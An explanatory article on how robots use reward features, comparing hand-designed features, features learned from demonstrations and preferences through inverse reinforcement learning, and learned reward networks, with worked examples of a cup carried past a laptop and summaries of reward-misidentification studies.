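# Reward features for robot tasks: designed by hand, learned from people, or written by language models

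## What reward features are and how a robot uses them

Reward learning is the part of robotics that uses human input to work out how people want a robot to carry out a task. An instruction such as "bring me the coffee" leaves most of the behaviour unspecified, including how high the arm should lift the cup, how direct a route it should take, and how much room it should give the laptop on the desk. A common approach is to give the robot a reward function, which is a rule that scores its behaviour, and let a planning algorithm search for the behaviour with the highest score. Features are the measurable quantities the rule uses, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop.

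### States, trajectories and the linear reward

A state describes the scene at one moment. Its raw form is a list of numbers with little obvious meaning. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the raw state of a seven-jointed robot arm held 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and nearby objects, plus a matrix for the orientation of the hand. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states the robot passes through during the task.

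A feature is a function that turns the raw state into one number meant to measure something that matters for the task. To help keep coffee off a laptop, Bobu and colleagues used max(0, 0.3 − d), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. The value is zero when the hand is more than 30 centimetres away and rises to 0.3 when it is directly above the laptop. Their other features included the hand's height over the table and how far the coffee cup tilted from upright.

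The usual way to get from features to a reward is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + … + θₖΦₖ(τ)

Here Φ(τ) contains the sum of each feature's values over the states of the trajectory, and the vector θ contains the weights. Each weight sets how much its feature counts and in which direction, so a negative weight acts as a penalty.

Separating features from weights is useful because listing what matters in a task is fairly easy, while putting a number on each consideration is much harder. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive well but did not believe they could write down a reward for "driving well", so they assumed the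 features were known and used an algorithm to learn the weights.

### A cup, a laptop and two paths

In a constructed example, the laptop sits at (0, 0) on a desk, with distances in metres. The robot must carry a cup from (−0.30, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.05) through one intermediate waypoint. Path A is a straight line through (0, 0.05) and takes the cup within 5 centimetres of the laptop's centre. Path B goes through (0, 0.35). The two features are path length and laptop proximity, with proximity defined as above and summed over the three waypoints. The weights are −1 for length and −4 for proximity.

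| Path | Length | Laptop proximity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, through (0, 0.05) | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.60 − 1.00 = −1.60 |
| B, through (0, 0.35) | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 − 0 = −0.85 |

The robot takes path B, because 25 extra centimetres of travel cost less than the close pass. With a proximity penalty below about 1 it would take path A instead. (Three waypoints keep the sums short, at some cost in accuracy: between waypoints, path B does come within 25 centimetres of the laptop, and a finer sampling would charge it a little for that.)

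### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation. A person provides demonstrations, which are trajectories showing how to do the task, and an algorithm looks for weights that explain them. As stated, the problem has no unique answer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if all the weights are zero, every trajectory ties for best, including the demonstrated ones. People also make mistakes, so a method that requires every demonstration to be optimal may find no informative weights.

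Ziebart and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by treating the demonstrator as someone who tends towards good trajectories without always choosing the best. In maximum-entropy IRL, the probability that the person picks a trajectory is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z adds up exp(R) over all the available trajectories, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The name refers to the derivation. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature totals of the demonstrations, and the exponential one has the greatest entropy among them, which means that it builds in no preference beyond what the totals require.

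If paths A and B are the only options, the person takes B with probability exp(−0.85) / (exp(−0.85) + exp(−1.60)) = 0.68. Some versions of the model, including the one Bobu and colleagues use, multiply R by a coefficient β for how closely the person's choices follow the reward. Maximum-entropy IRL sets β to 1. At β = 0 the person would choose at random, and at β = 4 the probability of path B would be 0.95. Multiplying every weight by four has the same effect as setting β to 4, so large learned weights may reflect a consistent demonstrator as much as strong preferences.

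Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible, which an algorithm can do by small repeated steps. Each step adds to θ a multiple of

(average Φ in the demonstrations) − (average Φ that the model expects)

Suppose the person demonstrates path B. Its totals are 0.85 for length and 0 for proximity. Under the current weights, the model gives path A a probability of 0.32 and therefore expects totals of 0.77 and 0.08. The demonstration contains more length than expected and less proximity, so the penalty on length should shrink and the penalty on proximity should grow. A step of size 1 moves the weights from −1 and −4 to −0.92 and −4.08, and the probability of path B creeps up to 0.69. The steps stop when the two averages agree. (Bobu and colleagues print this update with a minus sign, which suits a cost that the robot minimises. For a reward the sign is plus.)

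Under a linear reward, the expected reward depends on behaviour only through the expected feature totals. A robot that matches the demonstrator's expected totals therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Abbeel and Ng also give a bound for approximate matches. If the two vectors of expected totals lie within a distance ε of each other, and the true weight vector has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

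The guarantee covers behaviour in the setting where the totals match, but it doesn't ensure that the algorithm has found the person's weights. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their algorithm may not find them. The cup example shows how far off the weights can be. If the person takes path B in 68 of 100 demonstrations, the weights (−1, −4) reproduce that frequency. So do (1.5, −1.5), which reward the robot for every extra metre, and (3, 0), which ignore the laptop and favour long routes. Paths A and B differ by the same 0.25 in both features, so the effects of the two features can't be separated using these demonstrations. An algorithm that starts from zero weights ends up at (1.5, −1.5). The error becomes visible only when someone moves the laptop off the desk and the robot starts to take the longest route.

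Offering more varied paths narrows the range of weights that could explain a person's choices. For example, we could add path C, a wide detour of 1.34 metres through (0, 0.65). With weights (−1, −4), it scores −1.34, worse than path B. With weights (1.5, −1.5), it scores 2.01, better than every other path. If a person could take path C and hardly ever does, that rules out a bonus for length. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) place this ambiguity about weights at the core of IRL and present the main algorithms as different ways of resolving it. They also note that the exponential formula holds as written only when each action has a certain outcome. Otherwise, it must also include the state transition probabilities. Treating outcomes as certain seems a tolerable approximation for an arm moving slowly among still objects.

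Real problems have far more than three trajectories, and most of the computation goes into finding the expected feature totals under the model. Ziebart and colleagues worked with a road network, where they could calculate these totals by passing probabilities backwards and forwards through the network. A robot arm has a continuous set of possible motions, so Bobu and colleagues estimate the totals from sample trajectories that score well under the current reward, which requires planning again each time the weights are updated.

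In the road study, Ziebart and colleagues predicted taxi drivers' routes with only 22 features. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and modelled the region as more than 300,000 road segments. Each feature was a total for the route, such as the miles on one type of road or the number of hard left turns. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Given the start and the destination, the model predicted a route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual one. The best competing IRL method reached 77.7%, and a baseline that picks the fastest route from expected travel times reached 72.4%. The same 22 weights served for every destination, and because they apply to kinds of road, they carry over to streets that no driver in the training data had used.

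### What a feature set rules out

This compression also limits the reward, which can only distinguish between states that the features distinguish. In the cup example, an upright cup and a tipped one have the same path length and laptop proximity, so they receive the same reward whatever the two weights are. Bobu and colleagues describe choosing a finite feature set as cutting short an infinite collection of functions that together could express any reward, and they stress that this restriction holds whether the model on top is a weighted sum or a neural network. A network that takes only length and proximity as inputs can combine them in any way, but it still has no access to the tilt of the cup.

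Missing features matter more when they account for more of the true reward. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term, their algorithm's shortfall from the expert is at most proportional to the largest value of that term in any state. They call this graceful degradation, which is a fair description when the leftover is small. But if the features omit something important, such as whether the robot spills coffee on a laptop, the leftover is large and the bound permits a large loss.

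*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which a feature set can be wrong:

- **It lacks a feature.** Something the person cares about goes unmeasured, like the tilt of the cup above. Without the laptop feature, the robot in the example would take path A.
- **It holds irrelevant features.** Suppose the set also measures the distance to a bowl that nobody minds the cup passing over. If the bowl stood next to the laptop in every demonstration, the data cannot show which of the two objects the person was avoiding, and some of the weight may settle on the bowl. Extra features also raise the demand for data: the number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of features.
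- **It has a feature at the wrong level of generality.** A person who says "keep the coffee away from my laptop" probably means electronics. A feature that measures distance to the laptop alone reads zero when the cup passes over a phone. The opposite mistake is possible too, since a feature covering every object on the desk would steer the cup away from its own coaster.

These errors can occur together. People tend to notice a missing feature as soon as the robot does something they dislike, but an overly narrow feature can go unnoticed as long as the laptop is the only device on the desk.

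To measure how much damage a faulty feature set does, experimenters usually fix a ground-truth reward in advance, let the robot learn from feedback consistent with it, and then score the robot's behaviour under the ground truth. Raw scores are hard to compare between tasks, so *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a normalised reward:

normalised reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

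R is the ground-truth reward of the trajectory the robot chose, and R_best and R_worst are the rewards of the best and worst trajectories. A value of 1 means optimal behaviour and 0 means the worst case. If the true weights are (−1, −4) and A, B and C are the only paths, then B scores 1, A scores 0 and C scores about a third. These scores are sensitive to the reward of the worst trajectory. Adding a trajectory with a reward of −10, such as one that lingers over the keyboard, raises A's score from 0 to 0.92, although A still takes the cup within 5 centimetres of the laptop's centre. A normalised reward of 0.9 can therefore describe behaviour that the laptop's owner would not accept, and scores from experiments with different worst cases are not directly comparable.

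The features can come from three sources. Engineers can write them by hand before the robot goes into use, based on what they expect to matter. The robot can also learn them from human data. A person can give input specifically to teach a feature, or the robot can learn features implicitly, as in deep IRL, where a neural network maps the raw state to reward with no features named in advance. Finally, a large language model can write them as code from a description of the task or a user's own words.

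## Features designed by hand

To write a feature by hand, an engineer has to turn a wish such as "keep the cup upright" into arithmetic on positions and angles. The laptop formula given earlier is one of several that Bobu and colleagues wrote for their experiments with a JACO robot arm:

| Feature | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | z(hand) − z(table) | Metres above the surface |
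| Cup tilt | 1 − cos α | 0 upright, 1 on its side, 2 upside down |
| Laptop zone | max(0, 0.3 − d) | 0.3 directly above the laptop, 0 from 30 cm outwards |
| Personal space | max(0, 0.3 − √(Δx² + (Δy/3)²)) | 0.3 at the person, falling to 0 at the edge of an ellipse |

Here α is the angle between the cup's axis and the vertical, and d is the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop. Δx and Δy are the hand's sideways and forward distances from the person.

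### Choices inside the formulas

The designer must choose a radius for the laptop formula. A radius of 30 centimetres from the centre extends only 12.5 centimetres past each side of a laptop 35 centimetres wide. The designer must also choose a shape. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a sphere around the laptop, whereas the formula above describes a column that extends upwards without limit. If both have a radius of 30 centimetres, a cup 35 centimetres above the keyboard gets a value of zero from the sphere and the maximum from the column. Since spilled coffee falls straight down, the column is probably closer to what the laptop's owner wants.

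A feature's scale also affects the reward, and is easier to overlook. Tilt runs from 0 to 2 and the laptop zone from 0 to 0.3, so with a weight of −10 on each, an upside-down cup lowers the reward by 20 at every time step and a cup directly over the laptop lowers it by 3. Equal weights therefore don't give the two features equal importance. The tilt value also changes very little near zero. Tipping the cup by 10 degrees produces a value of 0.015, less than 1% of the maximum, although a full cup may already be close to spilling.

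Bobu and colleagues describe the personal-space feature as counting three times as much in front of the person as at the side. But the formula divides the forward distance by three, which stretches the zone to 90 centimetres in front and leaves it at 30 centimetres on either side. The penalty is three times as large in front only at a distance of 22.5 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, it is 0.27 in front and 0.20 at the side. Squaring Δy also makes the zone extend 90 centimetres behind the person. If x and y are fixed to the room, the ellipse does not turn with the person, so its long axis points to their side after they turn their chair by 90 degrees. None of this matters while the person sits still and faces the arm, so such a formula can pass every laboratory test.

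The formulas all measure from the robot's hand, so its elbow can sweep across the laptop without a penalty. The choice of measuring point also matters in the set-up of *CALM* (2026), which studies where people intervene as a robot approaches them. A humanoid robot starts 3.5 metres from a seated participant and walks straight ahead with its arms in one of four fixed postures, which place the hands 0, 25, 35 or 45 centimetres in front of its torso. A personal-space feature that measured from the robot's base would give all four postures the same value at the same point on the path, even though the hands are up to 45 centimetres closer to the person in some postures than in others.

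### Why a good small set needs little data

Once an engineer has chosen the features, only the weights have to be learned from human data. The 2020 study by Bobu and colleagues used three features: the sum of squared speeds along the trajectory, distance from the table, and the laptop sphere. They allowed each weight to be 0, 0.5 or 1 and then scaled each vector of weights to length 1, which left only 19 distinct vectors.

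In one experiment, 12 people were asked to guide a JACO arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, keeping it away from a laptop. For 10 of the 12, a single demonstration was enough to identify the correct candidate with high confidence. The other two had passed too close to the laptop.

Hand-written features also build in knowledge that a robot would otherwise have to learn from examples. The laptop formula takes the laptop's position as an input, so the same weight applies when someone moves the laptop, provided the robot knows where it is. A reward learned from raw coordinates might instead penalise a fixed spot on the desk.

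A small set of features can still cover a fair range of preferences. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) simulated people's preferences for how a robot arm should hand over a coffee mug, using five hand-written features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, plus the orientation of the mug. Each feature could attract, repel or not matter, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where no feature matters. Picking one of them takes about as much information as eight yes-or-no answers. But this is enough only if the list contains the right features, and Hwang and colleagues warn that poorly chosen features can lead to unsafe behaviour. Their simulated people care only about features on the list, whereas real people may also care about other things.

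### What happens when a feature is missing

Suppose the engineer in the cup example forgot about the laptop. Path length is then the only feature, and the reward for a path is −w times its length, where w is the penalty per metre. Path A is 0.60 metres long and path B is 0.85, so the maximum-entropy model gives

P(B) = exp(−0.85w) / (exp(−0.85w) + exp(−0.60w)) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.25w))

The person still cares about the laptop and demonstrates path B. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.44 when w = 1 and 0.5 when w = 0, and the probability exceeds 0.5 only if w is negative. Fitting makes the demonstration as probable as possible, so it pushes w below zero and turns the penalty on length into a bonus. With a single demonstration, w keeps falling without limit. Path B has a probability of 0.92 at w = −10 and 0.99 at w = −20.

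Variation in the person's choices does stop the estimate of w, but at the wrong value. Someone whose true weights are −1 for length and −4 for laptop proximity takes path B in about 68 of 100 demonstrations, and the best fit to those is w = −3. The model then reproduces exactly how often the person chooses A and B, so more data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty in this estimate. Once path C, the 1.34-metre detour, becomes available, it scores 4.02, against 2.55 for B and 1.80 for A. The robot therefore takes C, the longest path, although the person took the longer path B only to avoid the laptop.

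The problem appears when the demonstrations include path C. With the same true weights, the person would take A, B and C about 23%, 48% and 29% of the time. The best fit using length alone is w = −0.08, which predicts roughly a third for each path. B is neither the shortest path nor the longest, so no value of w can make it the most likely choice.

### Low confidence as a warning sign

A robot can measure this kind of poor fit by estimating β, which describes how closely a person's choices follow the reward. Bobu and colleagues (2020) estimated β together with the weights and treated it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person did. Scaling up the weights has the same effect as raising β, so they fixed the weight vector's length at 1 to make values of β comparable.

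In the three-path example, the correct features give β = 4.1, which is the length of the vector (−1, −4). Without the laptop feature, β falls to 0.08. If only paths A and B exist, however, the faulty feature set gives β = 3 and a bonus for longer paths, so the high β hides the missing feature. A designer who knows that nobody wants longer paths for their own sake can rule out negative values of w. The best β is then zero, which again indicates a problem. Bobu and colleagues restricted their weights in this way for the demonstration experiments, for practical reasons, though they say that the method doesn't require it in general.

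The researchers tested the idea by asking the same 12 people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's three features measured. The robot correctly estimated the lowest values of β and did not clearly favour any of the weights. When people started from a different position, some of their demonstrations also happened to stay well away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered that confidence because the others had not stayed well away from it.

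Physical corrections need a faster calculation, since the person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot works out how the push u would change its trajectory and how much each known feature would change as a result. It then looks for u\*, the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature values, and compares the two:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

In this formula, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort. The idea is that people don't waste effort, so a push that looks wasteful was probably aimed at something the robot cannot measure.

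Suppose a robot's only feature is the height of a cup, a push has a sideways and a downward component, and λ = 1. One person pushes down with strength 3 and drifts sideways by 0.5. The gentlest push that would change the height by the same amount is straight down with strength 3, so the squared strengths of the two pushes differ by 0.25 and β = 4. Another person pushes sideways with strength 4 and down with strength 1. A downward push of 1 would have changed the height by the same amount, so the difference is 16 and β is about 0.06. The second person was probably trying to change something other than the cup's height.

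When a person's push corrects something the robot's features don't cover, a standard learner changes the wrong weight. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person turns a cup upright while the robot knows only about distance from the table. The learner attributes the correction to that distance and changes the weight on it, and the arm starts to oscillate. Bobu and colleagues instead scale each update by the probability that the known features explain the push. They estimated that probability from earlier corrections by 12 other people, knowing what each person had been asked to change.

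Another 12 participants then corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature outside the robot's set. Estimating β brought the final behaviour significantly closer to the intended one in those two tasks (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. We should expect this, because the method limits the damage of a correction but cannot carry it out. The sample was narrow, as participants were aged 18 to 30 and came from a university campus, and most had a technical background.

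β can be low even when the robot has the relevant feature. The robot's feature for distance from the table summed the distances at every point of the trajectory. The best trajectory under that formula drops to the table immediately and skims along it, whereas most participants lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore appeared noisy, and the result was clear only when all 12 demonstrations were combined. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a faulty feature set from a faulty model of how people choose. They also expect missing features to become harder to detect as feature sets grow, because a larger set is more likely to contain a feature that happens to fit.

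By estimating β, the robot can detect that a feature may be missing, but not which one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when the estimate is low. In the later version of that work, Bobu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, without much tuning. Since the size of β depends on λ, a threshold from one robot may not suit another.

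### How expert designers go wrong

The table feature shows that a researcher can write a precise formula for something people care about and still miss how they care about it. Evidence from reinforcement learning, where a program learns behaviour by trial and error against a reward, suggests that this is common. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing rewards for a small simulated task. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, but a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so rewards that seem right for each action can add up to favour the wrong behaviour. For example, if a designer gives the robot a small bonus for every moment the cup is near its coaster, each of those moments looks good, but the robot earns more by hovering there than by putting the cup down.

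Booth and colleagues also found that designers overfit their rewards to the algorithm they were using. A designer adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well with one algorithm, but the same reward may work badly with another. This matters for hand-written features because engineers often choose those by trial and error too.

Published rewards have similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to reward functions from research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is whether the reward ranks a successful trip above never moving, and never moving above a crash. A reward can fail because its features omit something or because its weights are badly set, so this is evidence about reward design as a whole more than about features alone.

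### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts make such mistakes, a robot has reason not to take their rewards literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017 to address this problem. As Bobu and colleagues summarise it, the method treats the reward a designer wrote for particular environments as evidence about the reward they actually want. It assumes that the written reward leads to roughly the right behaviour in those environments, but not necessarily in others.

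Let θ be the intended weights and let Φ̃ be the feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's own environments. The probability that the designer would write that reward is proportional to exp(β θ·Φ̃). Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over θ.

Suppose the feature set also measures proximity to phones, but every desk the designer tested had a laptop and no phone. The designer wrote weights of −1 for length, −4 for laptop proximity and 0 for phone proximity. Phone proximity was zero on every test path, so any phone weight would have produced the same behaviour. Seeing the reward therefore leaves the robot's belief about phones unchanged.

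Suppose a phone now sits where the laptop was, and the robot considers phone weights of −4, 0 and 4 equally likely. Taken literally, the written reward favours path A, which scores −0.60 against −0.85 for path B. Averaging over the three possible weights gives the same result. But if the phone weight is −4, path A scores −1.60, while path B scores −0.85 whatever the weight is. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore takes path B and keeps the coffee away from the phone. This protection comes from combining uncertainty about the weight with cautious planning, but it also makes the robot detour around objects that nobody minds it passing over.

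Inverse reward design helps with weights that the designer had no reason to consider. But the phone still has to be in the feature set, because a robot can be uncertain only about the weights of features it has. Bobu and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that keep a distribution over rewards, arguing that such methods estimate which of the available rewards is correct without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

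## Features learned implicitly from demonstrations and preferences

Hand-written features cover only what a designer thought of. Instead, an algorithm can take the raw state, or many simple measurements, and learn useful features while it fits the reward to human data, so nobody has to name them. But the algorithm keeps whatever helps it predict the data, which can differ from what the person cares about.

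### Building features from simpler parts

Early methods kept the weighted sum and searched for better features, because a weighted sum of simple measurements can't express some ordinary preferences. Suppose one measurement is 1 when the cup is full and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the cup is above the laptop and 0 otherwise. The person minds only a full cup above the laptop, so that state should score −1 and every other state 0. A full cup elsewhere must score 0, so the first weight must be 0. An empty cup above the laptop must also score 0, so the second weight must be 0. But then a full cup above the laptop scores 0 too. The reward needs another feature that is 1 only when both measurements are 1.

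Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), presented an algorithm that builds such logical conjunctions from a large collection of component features, using the demonstrations to decide which components matter. It returns the new features and a reward that carries over to any environment where the components are well defined. Levine and colleagues showed the learned driving behaviour on a stretch of highway they had not used in training. However, the demonstrations must provide enough information to narrow down a very large set of possible conjunctions. A conjunction can require each component to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so 20 components allow about 3.5 billion conjunctions.

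Ratliff and colleagues took a different approach in 2007 with MMPBoost, which adds features one at a time. The algorithm plans with its current reward, then fits a simple model to distinguish the states on its plan from the states the teacher visited. The model's output becomes the next feature. The model can be a regression tree, which predicts a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the state.

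In a 2011 follow-up, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun replaced the weighted sum with a learned nonlinear function of the features, and simultaneously estimated how relevant each feature was to the demonstrator. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) returned to a linear reward over conjunctions. All of these methods still need someone to supply the components.

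### Neural networks in place of named features

Deep IRL removes the supplied components too. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) replaced the weighted sum in maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network that maps a state to its reward. The last step of such a network is usually still a weighted sum:

R(s) = θ·h(s)

Here h(s) contains the outputs of the last hidden layer, the final set of intermediate values that the network computes. These outputs stand where the hand-written features stood, but training now adjusts them together with the weights. For any parameter w in the network, each training step is proportional to

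Σₛ (D(s) − E(s)) · ∂R(s)/∂w

D(s) is how often the demonstrations visit state s on average, and E(s) is how often the model predicts the person will visit it. Training therefore raises the reward in states the person visits more often than predicted and lowers it in states the person visits less often. If the features are fixed and w is the weight on one of them, the derivative is that feature's value, and the formula becomes the difference of averages used earlier to fit weights. Finn, Levine and Abbeel brought this kind of learning to robot arms in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) by estimating the sum Z from sampled trajectories and improving the sampler as the reward improved.

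The hidden outputs serve mathematically as features, but they may not correspond to anything a person would name. Suppose the reward a person wants has weights of −10 on cup tilt and −1 on height. A network could instead compute tilt plus height and tilt minus height, with weights of −5.5 and −4.5, and give every state the same reward. Demonstrations depend on the features only through the reward, so they can't provide evidence for the more readable pair.

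That ambiguity has no effect on what the robot does. A more serious kind stays hidden until the scene changes. A reward learned from raw positions can, as mentioned earlier, penalise a spot on the desk instead of the laptop. In the cup example, if the laptop stays at (0, 0) in every demonstration, a network can split the proximity weight of −4 between the two in any proportion without affecting the fit. Now someone moves the laptop to (0, 0.35), directly under the waypoint of path B:

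| Share of the weight on the desk spot | Reward for path A | Reward for path B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | −2.05 | A |
| Half | −1.10 | −1.45 | A |
| All | −1.60 | −0.85 | B, over the laptop |

When the laptop is moved, the robot carries the coffee over it if the learned reward puts about two thirds or more of its weight on the laptop's old spot on the desk. A thousand more demonstrations with the laptop in its old place would not rule out such a reward, but a few with the laptop elsewhere would. A raw state with dozens of numbers has many coincidences like the one between the laptop and its spot, and a handful of demonstrations rules out only some of them.

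### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a learned reward can do well on data not seen in training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, and still produce very bad behaviour.

Rewards can be learned from preferences, where a person compares two trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. The standard model of the person's choice is the maximum-entropy formula with the two trajectories as the only options. Training adjusts the reward to make the stated preferences as probable as possible.

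The experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy, or rule for choosing actions, on each task's ground-truth reward. They then produced 324 trajectories by replacing varying proportions of the expert's actions with random ones. They compared every pair of trajectories, using the ground-truth reward to label all 52,326 preferences without error.

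This was a generous set-up. The network's input included everything needed to work out the true reward, and the test set contained 1,770 further comparisons from 60 new trajectories. After fitting the reward, Tien and colleagues trained one policy on it by reinforcement learning and another on the true reward:

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on the true reward |
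|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These failures came from the learned reward, not from weak optimisation. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. In Reacher, for instance, the policy with a true reward of −42.7 had a learned reward of 45.0, while the policy with a true reward of −5.6 had a learned reward of only 3.4.

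The test missed the problem because its trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training trajectories. Optimisation searches for whatever scores highest, which can lie far outside that mixture. The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all 52,326 describe the same 324 trajectories.

The feeding task shows most clearly how this happens. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in metres, with negative values behind it. The relevant part of the true reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward was closer to −x. In front of the mouth, the two formulas give identical scores. At 10 centimetres behind it, the true formula gives −0.10 and the learned one gives +0.10, higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth. Most training trajectories approached from the front, so the comparisons rarely distinguished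 the two formulas, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, so the network gave a small positive weight to angular speed. Spinning produced speeds far above any in the data, so even with that small weight it earned more reward than reaching the target.

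In Itch Scratching, the true reward depends on whether the tool touches the right area, moves far enough from its last point of contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network never learned this combination of conditions, even when it was larger, had more data and received no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one hand-written input indicating whether a proper scratch had occurred, which suggests that a learned reward can still need a feature designed by an engineer.

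### The effect of inputs, noise and more data

Eight of the 13 numbers that describe a state and action in Reacher, including the joint angles and speeds, do not affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors a few at a time, performance improved almost linearly, and removing all eight led to a drastic improvement.

In Feeding, removing distractors brought no such benefit, because the error came from how the network used a relevant input, the signed distance to the mouth. Even a perfect list of relevant inputs would not have prevented this. An engineer would have ruled out the error from the start by writing the distance as an absolute value.

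Removing inputs also risks removing a relevant one. When the reward network for Feeding received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% with full information. (The 97% is far above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that the result for Feeding depends considerably on details of the training.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the low success rate came from a poorly learned reward.

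When a simulated person mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, but the resulting policies were much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

More data of the same kind helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, the rate stayed at about 1% or below. The problem is also milder when the true reward is simple. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger datasets produced a roughly correct learned reward.

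### Broader data and better questions

Tien and colleagues tested whether filling gaps in the data would prevent these failures, and in a preliminary experiment it did not. After each round of training, they sampled 10 trajectories from the current policy, added correctly labelled comparisons between these and the existing ones, and retrained both the reward and the policy. The added comparisons should have included examples of the network's mistakes, such as the spinning arm. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but success rates were still poor. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made performance worse, which they attribute to the policy exploiting errors in the penalty as well.

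Another approach is to choose the comparisons more carefully. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, study this when the trajectories already exist and the only choice is which of them to ask about. To test for reward confusion, in which a network attributes the effect of one feature to another correlated with it, they made six small grid-world tasks and deliberately built in such correlations. In some of the tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water predicts success in trajectories that go straight to the goal and end there. A network that learns to reward still water will therefore reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

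Their algorithm, IMPEC, keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's parameters and picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative about those parameters. The person then places that trajectory in a sorted list of all the earlier ones. Placing a trajectory in a list of 64 takes about six comparisons and shows how it compares with all 64. However, one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory relative to many others, and Chen and colleagues expect their method to be sensitive to noise.

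With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In one task, where the agent must cross a row of lava, it averaged 17.7 against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, and its results varied much less between runs. Most of the difference came from how often a run settled on the wrong feature. But each task had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. All the methods did badly at the task of going to a particular door.

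Choosing different questions can't make up for behaviour missing from the recorded trajectories. If no trajectory moves the spoon behind the head, the signed and the absolute distance both fit every comparison. A person who knows which feature is missing can instead teach it directly with feature traces, partial trajectories along which that feature steadily decreases.

### Reward models trained on robot video

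Since 2025, researchers have tried to solve the coverage problem by training a single reward model on videos of many robots doing many tasks. Each model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates the robot's progress on the task. Researchers then use the model to teach robots tasks whose demonstrations were not in its training data.

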